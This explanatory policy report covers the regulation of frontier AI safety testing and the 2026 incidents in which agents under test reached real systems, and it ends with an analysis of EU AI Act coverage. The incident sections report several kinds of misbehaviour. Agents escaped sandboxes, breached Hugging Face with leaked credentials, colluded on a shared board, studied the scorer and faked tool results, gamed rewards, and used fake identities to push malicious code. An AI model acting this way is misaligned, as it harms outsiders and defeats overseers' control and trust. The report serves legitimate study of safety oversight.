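# Regulating the Safety Testing of Frontier AI Models and Agents

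## How frontier AI models are tested before release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build these models and test them before customers get access. They increasingly test AI agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that they use to carry out tasks in many steps. An evaluation, or test, is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Most AI law takes effect only when a developer releases a model, which is after this testing. But in 2026, models being tested at several companies broke into the computers of outside organisations, so testing itself has become something to regulate.

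### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, the developer decides how much computing power and what data to use, and estimates what the model will be able to do. There is nothing to test yet, so safety work at this stage is forecasting. METR, which evaluates models independently of their developers, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers should forecast a model's capabilities and should not build a model that their protections cannot handle. Delaying a model is also easiest at this stage. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment with human intent, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

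Next, in a large training run called pretraining, the model learns patterns from a vast body of text. Further training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant with particular habits and limits. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Testing starts during post-training or earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, describes behaviour tests that ran throughout post-training and software that screened a significant share of the reinforcement-learning records.

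The developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot, and staff start working with one once it looks good enough. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as the tests during training looked satisfactory. For Mythos Preview, it first limited the snapshot to a small group for 24 hours while alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests to Anthropic's internal coding agents and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

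Developers mostly publish test results for the final snapshot, the version they intend to release. Release means making the model available to customers or the public, though each statute has its own definition. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Models also keep changing after their main tests, because developers retrain them and connect them to new tools. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March, the January results may describe a substantially different system.

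### Kinds of test

The simplest test gives the model a harmful request and records whether it refuses. This tells a developer little about agents, or about long conversations in which a user gradually changes the subject. Anthropic made a similar criticism of single-prompt tests in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

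Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do serious harm, mainly with biological or chemical weapons or in cyberattacks, and how far it could act on its own. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts compare the model with sources and specialists of differing quality. Anthropic also ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than with the tools of 2023. In one trial, people with biology doctorates tried to construct a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical flaws.

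Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives users, ignores limits or tampers with oversight. A second model often plays the user so that the developer can run thousands of conversations. The weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise them. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that the model had privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of the conversations in its main behaviour suite. Anthropic thought the rate low enough to trust the overall picture, though a regulator might reasonably be less comfortable with it.

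In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. Some attack the model's safeguards, looking for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past them. Others attack the developer's defences. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Rob Wiblin, who recorded a podcast about the exercise in May 2026, says the tester had to imagine himself as an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue copy inside the company.

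### Safeguards, tools and networks

If a model refuses to discuss a virus, testers can't tell how much it could explain. Developers therefore often test for dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to assist but has its safeguards left out or removed. This is called safeguards-off testing. Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum ability. The longer trials with human participants took too much time to run on the final snapshot, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier one and checked that the two had comparable abilities. The most sensitive findings therefore came from a less restricted version than the one partners received.

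An agent tested without a search engine or a command line will fail at tasks it could complete with them, so the developer would underestimate its abilities. Some tests also need a network connection, because the tasks involve downloading software, searching the web or attacking another machine. Anthropic partly blames its late discovery of problems in Mythos Preview on automated tests that could not imitate long sessions on networked computers.

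Testers try to limit the consequences of a model's actions by running it in a sandbox, a test environment of computers, network rules and accounts with a boundary around it. Containment means the measures that maintain this boundary. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists what OpenAI promised to strengthen, including isolation of any machine that runs model-written code, blocks on internet access, fewer privileges, better logs, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

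A single test can have more than one boundary. In one Mythos Preview test, the computer that the model controlled was separate from the system that held its weights. A simulated user told an early version to try to escape from the sandbox and send the researcher a message. The sandbox was meant to reach only a few preset services, but the model used a chain of weaknesses to gain broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. It did not show any ability to reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. The model had been told to escape but not to publish its method, which matters when deciding what a developer authorised.

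### Who takes part

The developer trains the model, chooses most of the tests and usually runs them. Third-party evaluators such as METR also design, host or run tests for developers. Some specialise, such as Irregular, a security start-up that carries out hacking tests. Government institutes also take part, notably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Government testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

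The developer, the evaluator or a cloud company may host the computers used in a test. One test can have several hosts, since the developer can run the model on its own servers while an evaluator runs the sandbox that the model controls. KTVU reports that Meta attributed an incident in August 2026 to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular that let its model onto the internet. In such an arrangement, the people who could have checked the network settings may not work for the company that built the model.

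### How a test can cause harm

For years the main worry about safety testing was that a test would miss a danger and the developer would release the model with false confidence. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only during monitored internal use, when the company counted a few dozen significant incidents. The worst behaviours were rare, so finding them took more transcripts than a day allowed. The testers also could not simulate very long sessions convincingly, and their small group did not reproduce the variety of ordinary use.

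The newer worry is that a test could itself harm people who have no connection with the product, while it is still running. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. Unlike a car that fails a crash test, an agent with hacking skills and a route to the internet may not stay in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

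The remedies for these two worries conflict. To miss less, testers need longer tasks, more tools, real network conditions and versions without safeguards, each of which makes an accident worse if containment fails. METR recommended in 2025 that developers test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. The advice still looks right, but a law that only required more and earlier testing would also create more chances for harm, so it would need to cover the test environment as well as the results.

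### The assumption from product law

Legislators modeled most AI rules on product safety rules. Kwon and Casper identify three assumptions in this approach: development and deployment happen at separate times, risk comes from use by outsiders, and duties begin when the product enters the market. In the European Union, the link to product safety law is direct. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites legal scholars who root the Act in classic EU product safety law, and uses the Commission's guide to product rules to interpret the Act's terms.

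Testing before release suits toys and cars, where the main risk falls on the buyer, and METR grants that it would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR objects that a powerful model can do harm without reaching a customer. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training.

Oversight in other fields does not depend on a sale. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies submit trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing, and that nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data. The drug example is more relevant because drugs are also products for sale, yet their regulator still supervises the tests. Using sale as the trigger for regulation does have the advantage that outsiders can see when it happens. Kwon and Casper concede that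 it is hard to define a trigger inside a company, because a rule that is too broad burdens legitimate research and one that is too narrow is easy to evade.

### Internal use before release

Internal deployment is the hardest case to fit into the pattern of testing before release. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues object to "exclusively" because a model on public sale can also write training code or run safety research inside the company. Their definition therefore covers any model that performs such privileged tasks.

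OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to company documentation cited by Pistillo. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the model during those six months.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that during limited internal use the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. In one evaluation it got around its sandbox and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

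Within a few months, the same unreleased model had produced research, been tested and supplied material for new tests. Nobody could say on which day development ended and deployment began. The word "deploy" may settle part of the problem, since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the word could cover more than public release. The companies no longer treat the distinction as a safety argument either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

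### What a regulator must settle about any test

Whether the law covers a given test depends on what triggers the legal duty, which could be release, internal use, the model's size, or the act of testing. If the law applies, someone is responsible for the test environment, and the developer, the evaluator and the host may each have controlled a different part of it.

A regulator must also decide which events a company has to report, and how soon. If a model escapes on instruction, as Mythos Preview did, the escape is a test result, but a model that then publishes its method has gone beyond the test, even if nobody suffers a loss. It is also hard to check that a test was safe, because nearly all public information about these tests comes from the companies that ran them.

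It is also unclear how long a rule will remain effective. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of the sandbox, but its new model kept trying and found a way past them in an hour.

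## Tests in 2026 that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have since published accounts of tests in which models acted against outsiders, and any rule on testing has to be judged against these cases. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, Anthropic's models were accidentally given internet access, and AISI's agents were given it deliberately.

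### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test on its own computers. The benchmark's maintainers had no part in running the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

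The two models in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model trained to be persistent, which OpenAI never meant to release. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published together. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block hacking.

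The agents had no direct internet connection, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then used login credentials that Hugging Face customers had left exposed online.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models or datasets. Later updates to OpenAI's first notice of the incident (2026)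 reported that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another to store data.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in the package service. One could not reach a protein data file it needed, and on 13 May another agent looking for the same file tried to get it with a stranger's leaked Hugging Face credential. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

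On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym. They saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had made themselves its administrators. They took the service offline on 5 July and told its maker about the flaw the next day. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

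OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is less reassuring because the staff who received the June alarm understood much of what was happening and let the test continue.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI said in its first notice that the models had gone to Hugging Face's database to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face also saw the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

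Wijk and colleagues came to a different view of the motive after studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Many of these agents had unsolvable tasks. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag without doing the work. They held back because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers.

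In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents already had what they needed to cheat successfully, and the attack turned up little that helped them trick the scorer.

The agents were studying the system that judged them, and some practised falsifying the evidence it relied on, so a developer could not solve the problem just by keeping the answers out of reach. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The agents' reasoning about the faked results concerned the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

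The written reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the shared research to be useful and partly because they generally tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to raise its own score.

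### Anthropic's review of its own tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude entered the production systems of three organisations without authorisation. In each case, Claude had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, the test environment of Irregular, the security start-up mentioned earlier.

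The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that left the environment connected to outside systems. Whether the developer or the contractor is legally responsible for such a mistake is a separate question.

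Each model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a practice hacking challenge, and had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, counts six runs across the three incidents. That is a low rate, about one run in 23,500, but it includes only the runs in which Claude broke into somebody's systems, and the earliest break-in, in April, went unnoticed for months.

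Meta also traced its August incident, described earlier, to testing by Irregular.

### The UK institute's own tests

AISI's researchers ran seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. The agents did not have to escape to reach outside systems, because the researchers had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. The researchers had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. Both choices were common practice in this kind of test.

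AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits. They occurred between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, then pressed one of them to approve the code, using several fake identities it had created. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which carried malicious code. Another agent, or possibly the same one, left accounts and instructions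 on GitHub that later agents found and reused.

The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring detected the agent only because the agent chose a conspicuous route.

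### How long it took

The table includes OpenAI's May activity as well as the July breach because agents were already using other people's credentials in May. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the tester | Notice to the affected party | Notice to an authority | Publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, leaked credentials in training and research | 13 and 26 May | Partial, around 26 May | — | — | 26 August | 105 days from 13 May |
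| OpenAI, breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face to law enforcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days to OpenAI's notice |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April (earliest) | 21–30 July | — | — | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| AISI, cyber ranges | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before 4 August | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days |

McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, dates Anthropic's earliest case to April, and Cyber Daily dates AISI's publication to 4 August. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it found the problem.

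The longest delays came before anyone at the testing organisation knew what had happened. AISI discovered its incident three days after the first unsanctioned action, and OpenAI took nine days after the breach to connect it with its own agents. Anthropic took at least 82 days in its earliest case, counting from the last day of April, the latest the break-in could have happened.

The testers disclosed the incidents quickly once they knew about them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and went public the next day. AISI published a week after its alarm, and Anthropic published within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would therefore have changed little in these three cases. Statutes define an incident differently, so whether any of the three was legally reportable depends on which statute applies.

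Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried out the attack.

Hugging Face had also struggled to investigate the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It finished the work with an open-weight model on its own computers. The company could reconstruct what the attacker had done, but the evidence of who had sent it was in OpenAI's logs. The victim of a test that goes wrong may therefore not know that a test was involved.

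### A containment problem or a model problem?

McKerchar argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were both containment failures, and that the outcome still depends on long-established security practice. Details of both cases support this. OpenAI let many separate workloads share one package service and one set of credentials, and it restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the service. In Anthropic's case, someone had left a connection open.

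OpenAI accepted only part of this explanation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI's review of past training supports that conclusion. One task required an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that agents were more likely to use the message board when allowed to reason for longer. Because training had rewarded the habits that later caused the trouble, a better sandbox would have stopped the agents from getting out but would not have removed those habits.

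One of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but stressed that this was a personal opinion.

The Anthropic cases fit the containment explanation best. The models had false information about where they were, and an agent that believes a target is simulated may attack a real one without intending to break the rules. The AISI case fits it worst, because the agents were allowed on the internet and no containment had to fail. AISI is unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Still, the agents chose to invent people to pressure a maintainer, and network settings do not explain that choice.

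Badly designed tasks contributed to both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved correctly, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go outside the intended limits to succeed. Checking that each task can be solved would be an easy precaution, but not a complete one, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

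Instructions also affect how a model behaves in tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround its commercial products, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but the tests that went wrong had deliberately left those protections out. Testers could perhaps keep the instructions and remove only the filters, though that might lower the scores that the test is meant to measure.

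AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit what they did online, because it saw no need for such instructions with models already trained to behave well. In earlier years it had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment fast enough as the models improved.

### What the record cannot show

The organisations that ran the tests also chose when to describe what had gone wrong. OpenAI published its first notice after Hugging Face had made the breach public, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's notice. Disclosures were concentrated in July and August, but Anthropic's earliest case was in April and OpenAI's agents were using leaked credentials in May, so the timing of the disclosures is not evidence that models suddenly became dangerous that summer.

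Early reports also change. OpenAI first called the main model in the attack a "pre-release model", and a week later said it was a research prototype never intended for release. In the same update, OpenAI mentioned a few accounts that models had accessed during other evaluations, but did not say whose they were or what the models had done there. Its technical report identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1".

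The outside investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the agents in the attack, to read most of the material. They found it prone to errors and biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, which a harsh report might do, influenced their judgment in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

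The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI, and METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The published searches may also have been too narrow. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests, an obvious place to start after the Hugging Face breach. But the OpenAI agent that used a stranger's credential on 13 May was looking for a protein data file, not taking a hacking test.

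## Deciding whether the EU AI Act covers a test

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers in any country, so in principle it could apply to the tests that went wrong in 2026. Whether it does depends on several clauses that refer to one another. It is quickest to start with the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8), then check the exception for scientific research, and then consider the harder question of models that a developer uses internally without selling them.

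### Models, systems and the EU market

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and form part of many systems. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a model, and an agent that combines Sol with a command line and instructions is a system. The Act calls the company that develops a model or system and brings it to market the "provider".

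A provider's duties begin when it places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. Placing on the market means first supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a user or for the provider's own use in the Union. The Act has no equivalent of putting into service for a model on its own, which causes much of the difficulty over internal use.

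Article 2(1) lists the people and companies to whom the Act applies. The amended text is in *Article 2*, part of the online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The list includes providers that place a model on the EU market or put a system into service there, wherever they are established. It also includes organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and foreign providers and users of a system whose output is used in the Union.

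### Testing before a model reaches the market

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to the work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed other parts of Article 2 but did not change paragraph 8.

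The exclusion in Article 2(8) concerns the model that a company is working on. Pistillo points out that it does not concern a model that the company uses to do research. The exclusion is therefore relevant when engineers test a new model's hacking ability, but it does not cover an older model that writes the new one's training code.

The Article 2(8) exclusion also ends once a provider places the model on the EU market, even for tests identical to those the provider ran a month before release. Anyone assessing a test of a product already on the market can therefore go straight to the provider's duties.

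Pistillo finds it unclear which activities before release the exclusion covers, since development could include all of planning, pretraining and post-training, or only some of them. This uncertainty matters less for a safety evaluation, because the paragraph explicitly mentions testing.

Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, limits this exclusion. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, providers must still comply with the Act when they market a system that results from the research or put it into service. A developer can therefore test an unreleased model without the Act applying at the time, but may later have to account for that testing if it sells the model in the EU.

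### When an agent reaches the live internet

The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not cover a test in which an agent breaks into a stranger's server, even though the agent is acting in the real world. Article 3(57) defines such testing more narrowly than the phrase suggests, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

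OpenAI's July test fits this definition badly. The company ran it in a closed environment to measure hacking ability, not conformity with EU law. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents, and OpenAI's instructions don't include breaking into Hugging Face. AISI's test comes closer because the researchers deliberately left internet access open, but they were comparing two simulated networks, not checking conformity with the Act.

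The Act's rules for real-world testing were written for trials of products on people who agree to take part. Article 60, as amended, lets providers of listed high-risk systems test them before marketing, under a plan that sets out the objectives, method, places, people, duration and monitoring. A new Article 60a lets member states permit similar tests of AI in certain regulated products. The Act defines the "subjects" of these tests as people who participate in them, and informed consent as their voluntary agreement after learning about the test. The software maintainer whom AISI's agent pressed to accept malicious code had not agreed to take part and did not know about the test.

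A court could still hold that any test with live internet access takes place in real-world conditions, in which case the provider would lose the exclusion. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the line between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred, which leaves room for misuse.

Losing an exclusion does not create a duty, so the judge would still have to find under Article 2(1) that the provider had placed the model on the market or put the system into service. The specific rules in Article 60 would not help, since they apply only to high-risk systems.

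The definition of real-world testing in Article 3(57) offers one more argument. Such testing does not count as putting a system into service if the tester meets the conditions of Article 60 or of Article 57, which sets up supervised testing programmes run with public authorities. (The Act calls these "regulatory sandboxes", but they are unrelated to the technical sandboxes that contain agents.) A regulator might infer that real-world testing does count as putting into service if the tester does not meet those conditions, and so apply the Act to a badly contained test of an unreleased agent. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the test would still have to match the rest of the definition and would probably have to take place in the Union.

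For most tests of unreleased models, then, an agent's escape does not bring the test under the Act.

### The exception for scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models from the Act if they were developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service solely for that purpose. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(8), this one has no end date, so a developer with an unreleased research model might prefer to rely on it.

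Pistillo reads the exception narrowly, excluding models with several purposes and ordinary models that happen to help with research. Recital 25 supports this reading, since systems outside the exception should remain subject to the Act even when used in research and development (Future of Life Institute copy). The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is outside the Act only until the provider markets the result or puts it into service.

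The Act does not define scientific research or product research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation of chemicals, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. From this he takes two criteria, the scale of the work and its purpose. Work on "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it, counts as scientific research on both criteria. So does work on the small models that researchers build to understand how neural networks compute. Improving the use of chips in a training run would be product research.

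Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection regulation treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific at any scale. Purpose alone is not a reliable criterion either, because a company may later use a general finding to train its next product.

OpenAI, for example, had no plan to release its research model, which helps a claim to the exception, but it trained the model to be persistent, which would be useful in a commercial agent. The comparison with REACH creates another difficulty for OpenAI. The guidance on REACH defines controlled conditions by the measures in place to limit the exposure of people and the environment, and Pistillo suggests that this control may explain why scientific research gets lighter treatment. If a European court accepted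 the analogy, a developer whose agents had escaped would struggle to show that it had worked under controlled conditions.

### Internal use

Neither exclusion applies if a developer has moved on from testing an unreleased model and now uses it for real work inside the company. Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers such use.

Pistillo bases his argument for coverage on the phrase "own use" in Article 3(11). The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the people using it are customers or employees. If a company intends an agent for internal work, that work is arguably its intended purpose. A US developer that gives its coding agent to staff in a European office would then have put a system into service in the Union. Pistillo also gives two other grounds for coverage. The company may count as a user of the system in the Union because its staff there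 work with it, or it may run the agent in the United States and send the results to European staff who use them.

These arguments all concern systems, but the duties that matter most for frontier developers concern models. Article 2(1) mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a model that is not on the market is outside the rules.

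Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and then puts that system into service. A model with no tools or permissions can do very little useful work, so developers nearly always integrate a model into a system before staff rely on it. If Pistillo is right, few internally used models would fall outside the Act. Kwon and Casper read Article 3(11) and Recital 97 in the same way, and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies. They also think a developer that uses AI to speed up commercial model development should not be able to rely on the scientific exception.

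The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) include a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market, as Pistillo notes. The Commission's *General FAQ* specifies that a provider has duties for a model used internally if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields expects the Commission to base its enforcement on them (*EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

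The condition about essential processes could be easy to meet. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. It would be hard to argue that a model writing that much of the code was not essential to the product.

The Commission's example is better understood as covering models in use rather than models being tested. A literal reading of the same condition could include safety testing, because a developer cannot responsibly sell a model that it has not tested. But that reading would make Article 2(8) almost pointless, and a non-binding guideline cannot override an article of the Act.

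Pistillo also points to the consequences of covering internal systems but not internal general-purpose models. The Act would then apply to a specialised tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but not to the most capable and dangerous models. He acknowledges, though, that legislators may have been content to regulate models less, because a commentary on the Act by Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt describes the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems.

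### The weakest steps

The case for covering internal use is reasonable, but some of its steps are much less secure than others.

The argument that the Act covers tests of models rests mainly on Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a rule, but a recital cannot depart from the rule itself, as the EU cases Pistillo cites show. Recital 97 also supports the opposite view. Under it, a provider has no duties for its own model if it uses the model only for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception only in a footnote, although a developer's lawyers would probably quote it first.

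The other argument, which stretches "placing on the market" to include a company's use of its own model, is even weaker. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words and admits that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

Location is also a problem, particularly for American developers, because "own use" must be use in the Union. Pistillo finds it unclear how courts will interpret this requirement. If every employee with access to a model works in California, the argument from own use does not apply.

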